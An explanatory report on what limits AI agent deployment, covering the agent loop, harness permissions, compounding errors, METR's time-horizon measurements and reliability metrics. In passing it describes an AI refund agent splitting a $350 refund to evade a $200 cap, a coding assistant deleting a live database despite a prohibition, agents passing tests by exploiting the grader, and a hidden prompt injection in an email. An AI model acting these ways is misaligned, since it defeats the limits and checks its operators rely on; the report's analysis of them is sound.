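# What limits the deployment of AI agents: memory, reliability and security

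## What is an AI agent, and when is a limit a bottleneck?

An AI agent is a language model (a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce more of it) that runs in a loop. It chooses an action, such as searching a database or sending a message, reads the result, and chooses again until it has finished the task. Companies sell agents that write software, answer customers and handle office paperwork. As of December 2026, the strongest agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, but most organisations give agents little unsupervised work.

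People usually attribute that gap to some mix of memory, reliability and security problems. Agents lose track of things they have already seen, they get a task right one day and wrong the next, and outsiders can trick them into harmful actions. These weaknesses are real, but it is harder to tell whether any of them is the reason organisations hold back.

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, complained at the end of 2025 that almost everyone who used the word "agent" in 2024 had meant something slightly different by it. He had settled on defining an agent as a language model that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, a 2026 post by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, adds that an agent works out its own steps instead of following a fixed script, as older automation does.

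### The agent loop

Take an online shop that puts an agent in charge of refunds. The agent can read the customer inbox, look up orders in a database and issue payments. The shop's policy allows refunds of up to $200 within 30 days of delivery, and everything else goes to a member of staff. A customer writes that a $60 kettle arrived broken. The agent then goes through the same sequence that Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent:

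1. **Goal.** The software around the model assembles a prompt from the shop's instructions, a list of available tools and the customer's email.
2. **Model call.** The model takes in the prompt and returns either a final answer or a request to use a tool. In this case it returns a request to look up the order.
3. **Tool action.** The model cannot touch the database itself, so the software runs the lookup.
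4. **Observation.** The software adds the result to the end of the prompt: delivered 12 days ago, $60, paid by card.
5. **Next call.** The model receives the whole prompt again, now longer, and requests a $60 payment to the card. The software makes the payment and adds the confirmation. On the call after that, the model returns a reply to the customer with no tool request, and the loop ends.

A run is one attempt at a task, from goal to final message. This run took three model calls and two tool actions. A coding agent can make hundreds of tool calls before it stops.

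The software around the model is called the harness. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) defines it broadly as everything through which a model receives context, uses tools, tracks its state and affects the world. Because the harness also controls when to retry a failed step or give up, Salman, Halgamuge and Susnjak (2026) argue in *Resource Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems* that tests should cover the complete system. They compared two general-purpose agents, OpenClaw and NanoBot, on 23 closely recorded prompts. Each fully completed 26%, but OpenClaw took about three times as long. The records lack full model settings, so the harness may not explain all of the difference in time.

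In Codex, each model call starts from nothing, so the harness resends the history each time. The prompt is therefore the agent's working memory, and its size is limited by the context window, which is measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). If each step adds 1,000 tokens, the prompt for the hundredth call carries 99,000 tokens of history, and the harness has sent about 5 million tokens of history across all the calls. This total grows with the square of the number of calls. Reusing earlier computation reduces the computation needed to process the history, as Bolin explains, but doesn't enlarge the window. When the history passes a threshold, Codex replaces it with a shorter stand-in.

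The harness also holds the permissions. Anthropic lets users set each action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block", so the shop might always allow order lookups, require approval for payments and block changes to customer addresses. A $200 cap written only in the prompt fails if the model doesn't follow it, so it is more reliable to have the payment tool reject anything above $200, whatever the model does. Codex's sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what the agent can reach or change, applies only to its built-in command-line tool, so tools that users connect from elsewhere need their own guardrails.

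### Where a refund can go wrong

Memory can fail within a run. Suppose the customer mentions early on that the shop has already given her $20 in credit. The run grows to eighty steps, the harness shortens the history, and the summary leaves out the credit, so the agent refunds the full $60. Memory can also fail between runs. Suppose a supervisor explains on Monday that refunds for gift-card orders go back onto the gift card. On Tuesday a new run starts from the original prompt, and the agent pays out cash again. To avoid this, the agent needs persistent memory, which is information it keeps and can use after a run has ended.

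In a reliability failure, the agent gets the result wrong even though every relevant fact is in the prompt. If the shop ran the agent on the kettle email ten times, the agent might pay $60 in nine runs and add the delivery charge in the other.

A security failure requires an adversary. The email might contain a line, invisible to a human reader, with instructions to send $200 to a different account. If the model follows that line, the shop has suffered a prompt injection, an attack in which text that the agent reads as data makes it follow an outsider's instructions. An adversary can also do damage by lying to the agent. *FraudBench* (2026) tests banking agents against callers who want them to do something unsafe, and the right outcome may be a refusal or a handover to staff. A low error rate offers less protection against attackers, because a fraudster can search for a mistake that only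 one honest customer in a thousand would trigger by accident.

Agents can break their limits with no outsider involved, for instance by splitting a $350 refund into two payments that each stay under a $200 cap.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on almost exactly this job. It simulates businesses, including a shop, in which a language model plays the customer and the agent works with database tools and a written policy. The shop's policy, reprinted in *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025), requires the agent to establish who the customer is, list the details of any change and get an explicit "yes" before making it. Even the strongest agents of mid-2024 succeeded on fewer than half the tasks. In the shop, their chance of getting the same task right eight times out of eight was below 25%. Those models are long out of date, but the scoring method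 is still good. It compares the final state of the database with the correct state, so an agent that issues the wrong refund fails the task even if its reply is polite.

### Approved work and unattended work

How much these failures matter depends on whether anyone reviews the agent's output before it takes effect. In assisted use, an agent might draft a refund for a member of staff to approve, while in unattended use it would issue the refund without review.

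Suppose an agent drafts refunds and gets 90% of them right. A clerk needs ten minutes to handle a refund by hand and two minutes to check a draft. If the clerk checks every draft and redoes the wrong ones, the average refund takes 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 3 minutes, a saving of 70%. In general, if *m* is the time to do the job by hand, *v* the time to check it and *p* the success rate, the agent saves time whenever *v* is less than *p* × *m*. In this example, a check must take less than nine minutes. Checking time therefore matters at least as much as the success rate, and even an agent that is right 99% of the time saves no time if checking its work means redoing it.

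This calculation assumes that the clerk catches every mistake, which is optimistic. Anthropic reports that users sometimes stop paying attention to repeated approval requests. If the clerk misses one error in five, 2% of refunds will still be wrong.

Without the clerk, it is much harder for the agent to pay for itself. If running unattended saves the shop $5 of labour per refund, the average mistake must cost less than $5 divided by the error rate.

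| Success rate | Wrong refunds per day | Highest average cost per mistake at which the agent still pays |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 100 | $50 |
| 99% | 10 | $500 |
| 99.9% | 1 | $5,000 |
| 99.999% | 1 every 100 days | $500,000 |

A wrong $60 refund, plus the staff time to fix it and an occasional lost customer, could easily cost more than $50. So the same agent, right 90% of the time, can save money when it assists staff but could lose money when it works alone.

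An average can also hide a rare disaster. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) cite a case in which the software company Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions that forbade it. They leave safety out of their overall reliability score because one catastrophe in a hundred runs would barely change the average. In a companion post, *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan say unattended work in high-stakes settings requires 99.9% to 99.999% reliability, and they doubt that agents built on language models are on course to reach it. They expect each tenfold cut in errors to be about as hard as the one before, so they reject a straight-line projection of their own data, which would have agents reaching full reliability in three years. Their view seems more plausible than the projection, but it is still a guess.

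### The year of agents or the decade of agents

The list of memory, reliability and security has several sources. An early version, which didn't include security, appears in a paper that the UK government published ahead of its 2023 AI Safety Summit. According to the paper, truly autonomous agents would need better accuracy, reasoning, planning, memory and self-correction.

In January 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2025), wrote that the first agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. Later that month, OpenAI's product chief, Kevin Weil, predicted that ChatGPT would go from answering questions to doing things in the real world (Axios, *2025 is the year of AI agents, OpenAI CPO says*, 2025).

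Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who had led self-driving at Tesla, answered in October in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He called this the decade of agents. He said agents "just don't work" because they lacked intelligence, could not use a computer properly and had no continual learning, so a user could not tell them something once and expect them to remember it. He based his timescale partly on self-driving cars, where a demonstration that works 90% of the time is only "the first nine" and every further nine takes the same amount of work. He estimated that his team got through two or three nines in five years at Tesla.

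Karpathy raised both the memory and reliability complaints. Others raised the security complaint, including Willison, who began 2025 expecting agents to fail, partly because he thought nobody could fix their gullibility. That autumn, the UK's AI Security Institute drew up a longer list from interviews with experts. The list, *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*, includes reliability, learning on the job, messy environments and work whose quality is hard to judge. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied to Karpathy in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy* that missing context and trouble with specific tasks held agents back more than a lack of intelligence, and that 2026 might be the proper year of the agent.

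Outside programming, the sceptics were mostly right about 2025. Newport's *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* describes OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent spending fourteen minutes trying and failing to pick a value from a drop-down menu. In programming, Karpathy's verdict was out of date after about two months. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy's revised view from February, that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". Progress on long software tasks had been steady for years by then. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates that the time horizon, the length of task at which an agent is predicted to succeed at a stated rate, doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

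The two camps also had different standards. Altman wrote in February 2025 that a software agent would be like a junior co-worker who needs lots of supervision, which is assisted use. Karpathy had in mind an employee or intern who could be given the work, so an agent can meet Altman's standard years before it meets Karpathy's.

### When a limit is a binding bottleneck

A limit is a bottleneck if removing it, with everything else unchanged, would noticeably increase deployment. Suppose a shop lets its agent draft refunds but not pay them, because one draft in ten is wrong. Perfect memory between runs would not change the shop's decision, but raising the share of correct drafts to 99.99% might. If it did, reliability was the bottleneck.

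Now suppose the shop also fears emails designed to manipulate the agent, and would refuse to let it pay for that reason alone. The shop will then let the agent pay only if both reliability and security improve. By the definition, neither limit is binding on its own, but the two together are. This makes failed fixes hard to interpret, because a fix can ease one limit with no visible effect while another still blocks deployment. Across thousands of organisations, fixing one limit can increase deployment, because some organisations face only that one.

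A weakness may therefore do no harm. An agent that learns nothing from one run to the next can handle refunds almost as well as one that does if the shop's refund policy fits on two pages, because the harness can put those pages into every prompt. Strong test results are also a poor guide to how much an agent helps in practice. In a randomised trial cited by Salman and colleagues, 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks in code they knew well. They took 19% longer with the AI tools of early 2025, though they had expected to be faster. The results of a later study of newer agents suggested a speed-up, but its size was uncertain.

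Better evidence comes in three forms, and the easiest to collect is user reports. Rabanser and colleagues cite an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people in which unreliability was the most common concern about AI. This is some evidence, but the question was about AI in general, and people keep using many things they worry about.

Deployment choices are better evidence, because the organisation has to give something up. If a company lets an agent read its email and draft replies but not make payments, it is giving up labour savings to avoid some risk. We cannot tell from the choice alone whether the company fears honest mistakes or fraud. It is also not always clear what the choice was, because a supposedly unattended agent could have hidden human helpers. Karpathy suspects that driverless taxis rely on remote staff more than passengers realise, though he says he does not know the details.

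The strongest evidence that a limit is a bottleneck is a change in use after that limit eases. In November 2025 Karpathy wrote about 80% of his code by hand and left 20% to agents, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* (2026); by December the proportions had reversed. He credited the new models' higher quality, their coherence over long tasks and their tenacity. He did not mention continual learning, which he had named in October as one of the things agents lacked. In his programming, continual learning was probably not the bottleneck, and the ability to stay on course through a long task probably was. But he is one programmer, several things improved at once, and he was still editing what the agents produced, whereas the refund agent's payments would go out before anyone had looked at them.

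## How long a task can agents finish, and how often do they succeed?

The refund for the broken kettle took three model calls, but a coding agent can need hundreds, and any of them can go wrong. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, a run of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*^*n*. Under this assumption, an agent that gets 99% of its steps right would finish only 37% of its 100-step runs.

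| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

By this arithmetic, an agent that makes a tenth as many errors per step can complete tasks with about ten times as many steps at the same overall success rate. Raising the success rate per step from 99% to 99.9% barely shows in a test of single steps, but it more than doubles the share of 100-step runs that succeed.

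Real agents don't follow the formula exactly, partly because they can fix their mistakes. A coding agent that breaks a program sees the error message and tries again. If it makes errors on 1% of steps but catches and fixes nine in ten of them, its effective error rate is 0.1% per step, and it finishes 90% of 100-step runs instead of 37%. This helps less when an action is hard to undo. The refund agent can repeat a failed order lookup, but it may not be able to recover a payment sent to the wrong account.

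The formula also treats every step as equally hard. Suppose 99 steps are certain to succeed and one is impossible, perhaps because the agent lacks a password. The average success rate per step is 99%, but no run succeeds. Errors can also cluster. If the agent misreads the goal in one run out of a hundred and gets every step of that run wrong, but makes no errors in the others, its success rate per step is also 99%, and it finishes 99% of its runs. An agent that gets 99% of steps right could therefore finish anywhere from 0% to 99% of its 100-step runs, so researchers have to measure success on long tasks directly.

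### Timing tasks by how long they take people

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, has done this since 2025, mostly with tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR first times contractors on each task. The contractors are skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, and they generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which limits the influence of one very slow person. For example, the geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. Each task usually gets about four attempts, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a reanalysis of the data by two Berkeley statisticians. For 29%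 of tasks the human times were missing or unusable, so METR used an expert's estimate.

Each agent then makes several independent attempts at each task, usually six or eight, and a program marks each attempt pass or fail. Reviewers check for runs in which the agent passed by exploiting the marking program instead of doing the work.

Agents pass fewer of the longer tasks. To summarise the decline, METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and falls from 100% towards zero:

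P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *T*₅₀)^*β*)

Here *t* is the task's length in human time, *T*₅₀ is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and *β* sets how steeply success falls around that point. Tasks from the same family, such as several variants of one puzzle, each get less weight so that a large family doesn't dominate the fit. Solving the equation for *t* gives the time horizon at any success rate *p*:

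*T*ₚ = *T*₅₀ × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/*β*)

At 80%, the term in brackets is 1/4. The steeper the curve, the closer together the 50% and 80% horizons are.

The horizon describes how difficult a task is, so an agent with a 12-hour horizon does not work for 12 hours. When agents succeed, they are typically several times faster than people. Separate short tasks also don't add up to a long one. METR would count 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could split them up. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand.

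By that standard, an online shop that handles 1,000 refunds a day has a very short task, repeated 1,000 times. It needs an agent that almost never fails at ten minutes' work rather than one that can sometimes finish a day's work, so the relevant measure is the agent's time horizon at a high success rate.

### Horizons at 80% and 99%

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler curve in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). He supposed that an agent has a fixed chance of failing in each minute of human work that a task contains, much as a radioactive atom has a fixed chance of decaying in each minute. This is the arithmetic of compounding errors again, with minutes in place of steps. The success rate halves every time the task gets longer by *T*₅₀, so:

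*T*ₚ = *T*₅₀ × ln(1/*p*) / ln 2

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of one hour. These are close to METR's estimates for Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest 50% horizon of any agent METR had measured by March 2026. The logistic curve can fit both horizons. Ord's curve has only one adjustable number, so if it fits the 50% horizon, it can't also fit the 80% one.

| Success rate | Horizon on the logistic curve | Horizon with a constant failure rate |
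| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 80% | 1 hour | 3 hours 52 minutes |
| 90% | 14 minutes | 1 hour 49 minutes |
| 99% | 11 seconds | 10 minutes |
| 99.9% | 0.2 seconds | 1 minute |

If refunds followed the same pattern as METR's software tasks, this agent would get a ten-minute refund right 92% of the time on the logistic curve and 99% of the time with a constant failure rate. The shop would have about 80 wrong refunds a day on the logistic curve, or about ten with a constant failure rate.

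The constant failure rate fits this agent worse than the logistic curve does, even though the logistic curve's shortest horizons look absurd. An agent that fails 20% of one-hour tasks at a constant rate would succeed at only 0.8¹², or 7%, of 12-hour tasks, but this one succeeds at 50%. METR also tried a Weibull curve, which extends Ord's model by letting the failure rate rise or fall with task length. It predicted the results on unseen tasks about as well as the logistic curve did. A Weibull curve through the two horizons in the example gives a 99% horizon of about four seconds, which is even shorter than the logistic one. So the very short horizons come mainly from the wide gap between the 50% and 80% horizons, rather than from the choice of formula.

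Tasks of the same length differ in how hard they are for an agent. This alone makes the overall curve of success against task length shallow, because the agent fails some short tasks and finds some long ones easy. A failure rate that falls with length therefore doesn't necessarily mean that agents grow more careful as they work. METR found such differences in difficulty with GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

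A 50% horizon is therefore a poor guide to any single task. Even if someone reran every failed attempt and could always recognise a correct result, GPT-5 would complete only about two thirds of these tasks, because it always fails the rest. A user who knew which tasks it always solves could delegate those immediately, but this is hard to know in advance. An agent's inconsistency on tasks it solves only sometimes is a separate problem.

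METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more very short tasks, which are harder to design and to time people on. The result would also be very sensitive to a few broken tasks or to details of the analysis. For example, agents occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial, which flattens the fitted logistic curve. When METR refitted the curve for Opus 4.6 as if the agent had passed every attempt at tasks shorter than 15 minutes, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the imagined agent was strictly better. The 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours. Putting nine hours and two hours into the formula gives a 99% horizon of nearly four minutes instead of 11 seconds.

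Agents may not have a 99% horizon. Research on human reliability suggests that people fail between one in 200 and one in 100 trivial tasks. If an agent fails slightly more than one in 100, its success rate won't reach 99% at any task length.

METR nevertheless expects horizons at higher success rates to show a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates. The curve fits give this some support. METR found, and Nguyen and Fithian confirmed, that a single slope for all agents predicts unseen results better than a separate slope for each. With a single slope, all horizons would double equally often, though the 99% horizon would start from seconds or minutes. But separate slopes may predict worse simply because they are hard to estimate. Agents could also keep getting better at hard tasks while making the same small share of silly errors on easy ones, in which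 case their 50% horizon would keep growing but their 99% horizon would hardly move.

### The latest measurements

By early 2026 the tests were nearly too easy to measure the best agents. In March, METR fixed a mistake in its curve fitting, which lowered its estimates of recent agents' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The corrected estimate for Opus 4.6 was 11 hours 59 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the model. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally, but she takes seriously the jump from January, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours. In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

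METR responded to this problem on 20 November 2026 with new evaluations by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*. The Newsroom America article gives the doubling time in the earlier plot as four months, compared with the seven months METR had estimated for 2019 to 2025 as a whole.

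Others have tried to fill the gap between May and November by extrapolation. One reconstruction, which Naam (2026) criticises in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts the 80% horizon of the best agents at 26.7 hours on 1 September. It converts the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks, into METR's units. The figure fits the general picture that agents often finish a day's work or more, but no agent attempted METR's tasks to produce it.

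### How firm the numbers are

The largest source of uncertainty is the choice of tasks. Before the November update, METR's suite had 228 tasks, the shortest one second long and the longest between 20 and 30 hours. Only 31 were eight hours or longer, and METR had measured human times for just five of them. The times for the other 26 were estimates.

Because the suite has so few long tasks, a handful can change the result a lot. About 15% of the suite is public, and when METR left those tasks out, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 dropped from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. The horizons of most other agents changed by only 5% to 10%. Almost all of the drop came from a few machine-learning problems in which the agent has to make something run better or faster, and Opus 4.6 is unusually good at these. METR thinks the drop is probably noise from using a small set of tasks. Training on the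 public tasks could also have caused it, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on them.

Human task times are also noisy. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of expert estimates fall within a factor of four. The most extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated, so the longest tasks are probably shorter than their labeled lengths, and the best agents' 50% horizons are probably too high. METR's rough correction lowers these horizons by about 30%, but the reduction could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 60%.

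*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) found an error that makes agents' horizons look too short. METR's task lengths leave out people who failed, and they might have needed much longer to succeed. Counting their attempts makes the tasks longer and raises agents' horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

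The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons themselves. If every task takes twice as long as METR thinks, every agent's horizon doubles and the growth rate stays the same. Only an error that changes with task length can distort the trend. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have used stronger people for the harder tasks, which the public data can't test. If it did, the long tasks would seem shorter than they are, and agents would have improved faster than the plot shows.

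Nguyen and Fithian question the ruler itself. The logistic curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for agents by the same amount. They dropped this assumption, and used the results of 26 language models on the 228 tasks to estimate how human time converts into difficulty for AI. In their version, the log-odds of success (the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) are

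*α* − *β* × *f*(log *t*)

where *α* measures the ability of the language model and *f* is a curve that all of them share. METR's method amounts to making *f* a straight line. The estimated curve is close to straight over most of the range, but it is almost flat between two and 30 minutes. A 30-minute task, in other words, is barely harder for an agent than a two-minute one.

GPT-4, from 2023, had a horizon of about four minutes, near the start of the flat stretch, so its successors could cross most of that stretch with a small gain in ability. Going from three minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Today's agents are well past the flat stretch, so the criticism weakens comparisons with 2023 more than comparisons between recent agents. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth in the plotted horizons, and their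 new curves predict held-out results better than METR's do. They suggest repeating the same check whenever a benchmark grows to include longer tasks, as METR's now has.

The logistic curve also doesn't explain why agents fail. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applies METR's method to a well-known collection of mathematical programming puzzles, treats the curve as a convenient summary whose results depend on the choice of people and problems.

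### Tidy tasks and messy work

Unlike most paid work, METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and a definite test of success. The contractors also started each task without prior context. METR therefore compares them with a new hire or a freelancer, and thinks its times probably overstate how long the same work would take someone who already knew the project. An agent with an eight-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a newcomer eight hours, but a colleague who has maintained the code for years might finish them in two. This is one reason an agent with a long horizon can be of little help to an expert working on familiar code.

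Agents also do worse when the work is messier. METR noticed this in its first time-horizon paper in 2025, when it rated its tasks for features that make real work awkward. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that no AI model of the time had a success rate above 30% on the messiest half of the tasks that took people a minute or more, and argues that this should have been the headline result. Those models are long obsolete, so the 30% figure doesn't apply to today's agents, but newer data suggest that agents still do worse on messy work than on tidy work.

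The best of these data come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which measures how well coding agents do on the company's own research. Their success depended heavily on the kind of work. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, agents completed 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours and succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the software that runs a finished model.

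Naam compares real-work data from OpenAI and Google with horizons in METR's units. At 80% success, the internal horizons are about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The reconstructed horizon for the best agents is 26.7 hours, which is 133 and 177 times as long. A fairer comparison, using estimates for the same models that the companies tested, still gives ratios of 33 and 41. At OpenAI, agents succeed about half the time on tasks of a few hours, but they reach 80% success only on tasks of about 12 minutes.

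The exact ratios deserve little weight. They depend on the conversion from the Epoch index, which may be a poor stand-in for METR's own tests. Some of the tasks that employees give agents may also be impossible, whereas METR removes broken tasks from its suite. If 15% of tasks were impossible, an agent would need to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, so a few impossible tasks could drastically shorten an 80% horizon. But only a very large error could account for the whole gap of more than thirtyfold, and employers have to deal with impossible requests anyway. The internal figures are probably the better guide for organisations that want to know how much work they can give agents.

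Work that needs judgment is even harder to assess. Much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises a task many times and training strengthens whatever scored well. This works best when a program can check each answer immediately. It is much harder to apply to choosing a research direction, because nobody may know for months whether the choice was good.

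METR's November update includes some tasks of this kind. In one, AI models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers judged the designs. Newsroom America reports that the researchers considered none of them useful, although newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, which is fast progress. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Both tasks come from METR's effort to see whether AI could take over AI research, so they cover only a narrow range of judgment. An expert has to read and grade each design, so results are slow to collect, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish.

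## Why do agents fail at tasks they are able to do?

Suppose two refund agents each get 80% of refunds right. One handles four kinds of refund correctly but always gets a fifth kind wrong, such as refunds for orders paid partly with a gift card. The other gets every kind right 80% of the time. A test that tries each task once gives both agents the same score. But the shop can make the predictable agent safe by sending gift-card orders to staff, whereas any refund from the erratic agent could be wrong.

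Running an agent on the same task several times shows whether it is unable to do the task or does it unreliably. Pass@k is the probability that the agent succeeds in at least one of *k* attempts, and pass^k is the probability that it succeeds in all of them.

| | Predictable agent | Erratic agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average success rate | 80% | 80% |
| Succeeds in all five attempts (pass^5) | 80% | 33% |
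| Succeeds in at least one of five (pass@5) | 80% | 99.97% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 |

Outcome consistency is a measure from the study of agent reliability by Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton. If an agent solves a task with probability *p*, the variance of its results is *p*(1 − *p*), which peaks at 1/4 when the agent succeeds half the time. Dividing the variance by this maximum and subtracting the result from one gives

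1 − 4*p*(1 − *p*) = (2*p* − 1)²

The score for a task is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The agent's overall score is the average over all tasks.

Raising the average success rate to the power *k* gives the right pass^k for the erratic agent only because that agent is equally good at every task and its attempts are independent. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) cites results for OpenAI's GPT-4o, which solved 61% of *τ*-bench's shop tasks on a single try and had about a 25% chance of solving a task eight times out of eight. If it had been equally good at every task, the second figure would have been 0.61⁸, or about 2%. GPT-4o was between the two imaginary agents, since it nearly always solved some tasks and was erratic on others.

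### What has improved and what hasn't

An agent can behave differently from run to run on the same task. A language model gives each possible next token a probability, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Rabanser and colleagues switched this randomness off where the models allowed it, but the results still varied because computers round numbers slightly differently depending on, for example, how many other requests a server is handling. One different word early in a run can lead to a different search and then a different plan.

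The study covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model attempted each task five times. The tasks came from *τ*-bench's simulated airline and from 165 questions in GAIA, which tests how well a general assistant can browse the web and work with files. The researchers split reliability into four dimensions with twelve metrics, borrowing from fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

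| Dimension | What the metrics measure |
| --- | --- |
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order and cost the same |
| Robustness | How much of its accuracy the agent keeps when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the instructions |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, whether it is higher for successes than for failures, and a combined score |
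| Safety | How often the agent breaks the rules, and how much harm it does when it does so |

Calibration, the match between confidence and success rate, has improved noticeably. A well-calibrated agent is right about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. Agents also break fewer rules. On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the least accurate agent avoids violations in 67% of tasks and the most accurate in 99%. The most common violation is a wrong charge or refund.

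Agents are not much better than before at telling their successes from their failures. The researchers take one success and one failure and check whether the agent was more confident in the success. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and the most accurate of the 15 agents scores 54%. An agent that reported 80% confidence in every refund, and got 80% of them right, would be perfectly calibrated, but the shop could not tell which refunds to check.

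Consistency has improved little too, according to Rabanser and colleagues. Small models are often as consistent as large ones or more so, perhaps because large models know more ways to tackle a task. The tracker's figures look a bit better than that. The four most accurate agents score between 0.81 and 0.87 for outcome consistency, while ten of the other eleven score between 0.55 and 0.73. The remaining agent is the least accurate, and it scores 0.80 because it fails so consistently. Even the top scores reflect a lot of inconsistency for work that nobody checks. With five runs per task, an agent would score 0.84 on average if it were perfectly consistent on 80% of tasks and equally likely to succeed or fail on each run of the rest.

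Most agents still performed well when the researchers made tools fail at random. Rewording the instructions hurt performance more, and the 15 agents kept between 76% and 96% of their accuracy.

The researchers had to fix their own tests. An early version of the consistency formula gave a zero to every task with mixed results, and some agents could find GAIA's answers online or in an accessible file. After the fixes, the newest models were still clearly more accurate than older ones, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors.

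The study uses only two benchmarks, each with one harness, and a different harness could change the results. The airline part has only 26 tasks because 24 of the original 50 contained errors. GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and others have since overtaken the newest models in the study.

Rabanser and colleagues accept that a model with perfect accuracy would need no separate measure of reliability. They argue that reliability still needs measuring because agents are far from perfect, researchers keep writing harder benchmarks, and two agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. This argument is stronger for a research lab than for a shop that uses an agent to handle refunds. Refunds don't get harder every year as benchmarks do, so greater capability should eventually make the agent consistent, though its error rate may level off well above one in a thousand.

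### The best current models on easy questions

In November 2026, researchers at Google published *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which tests how consistently models answer questions that most people find easy. A typical question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many in the foreground have no steam rising from them. The test has 544 questions in 136 families of four. The questions in a family need the same skill but differ in details such as names, the order of clauses or the layout of a picture. Eighteen models answered every question six times, without tools.

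The strictest score is the probability that a model answers all four questions in a family correctly on each of four attempts, for 16 correct answers in total. The researchers estimate it from the share of possible sets of four answers to each question that contain no mistakes. If a model gets a question right five times out of six, five of the 15 possible sets contain no mistakes, so its pass^4 on that question is one third.

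| Model | Right on a single try | Right 16 times out of 16 | 16 out of 16 if errors were spread evenly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |

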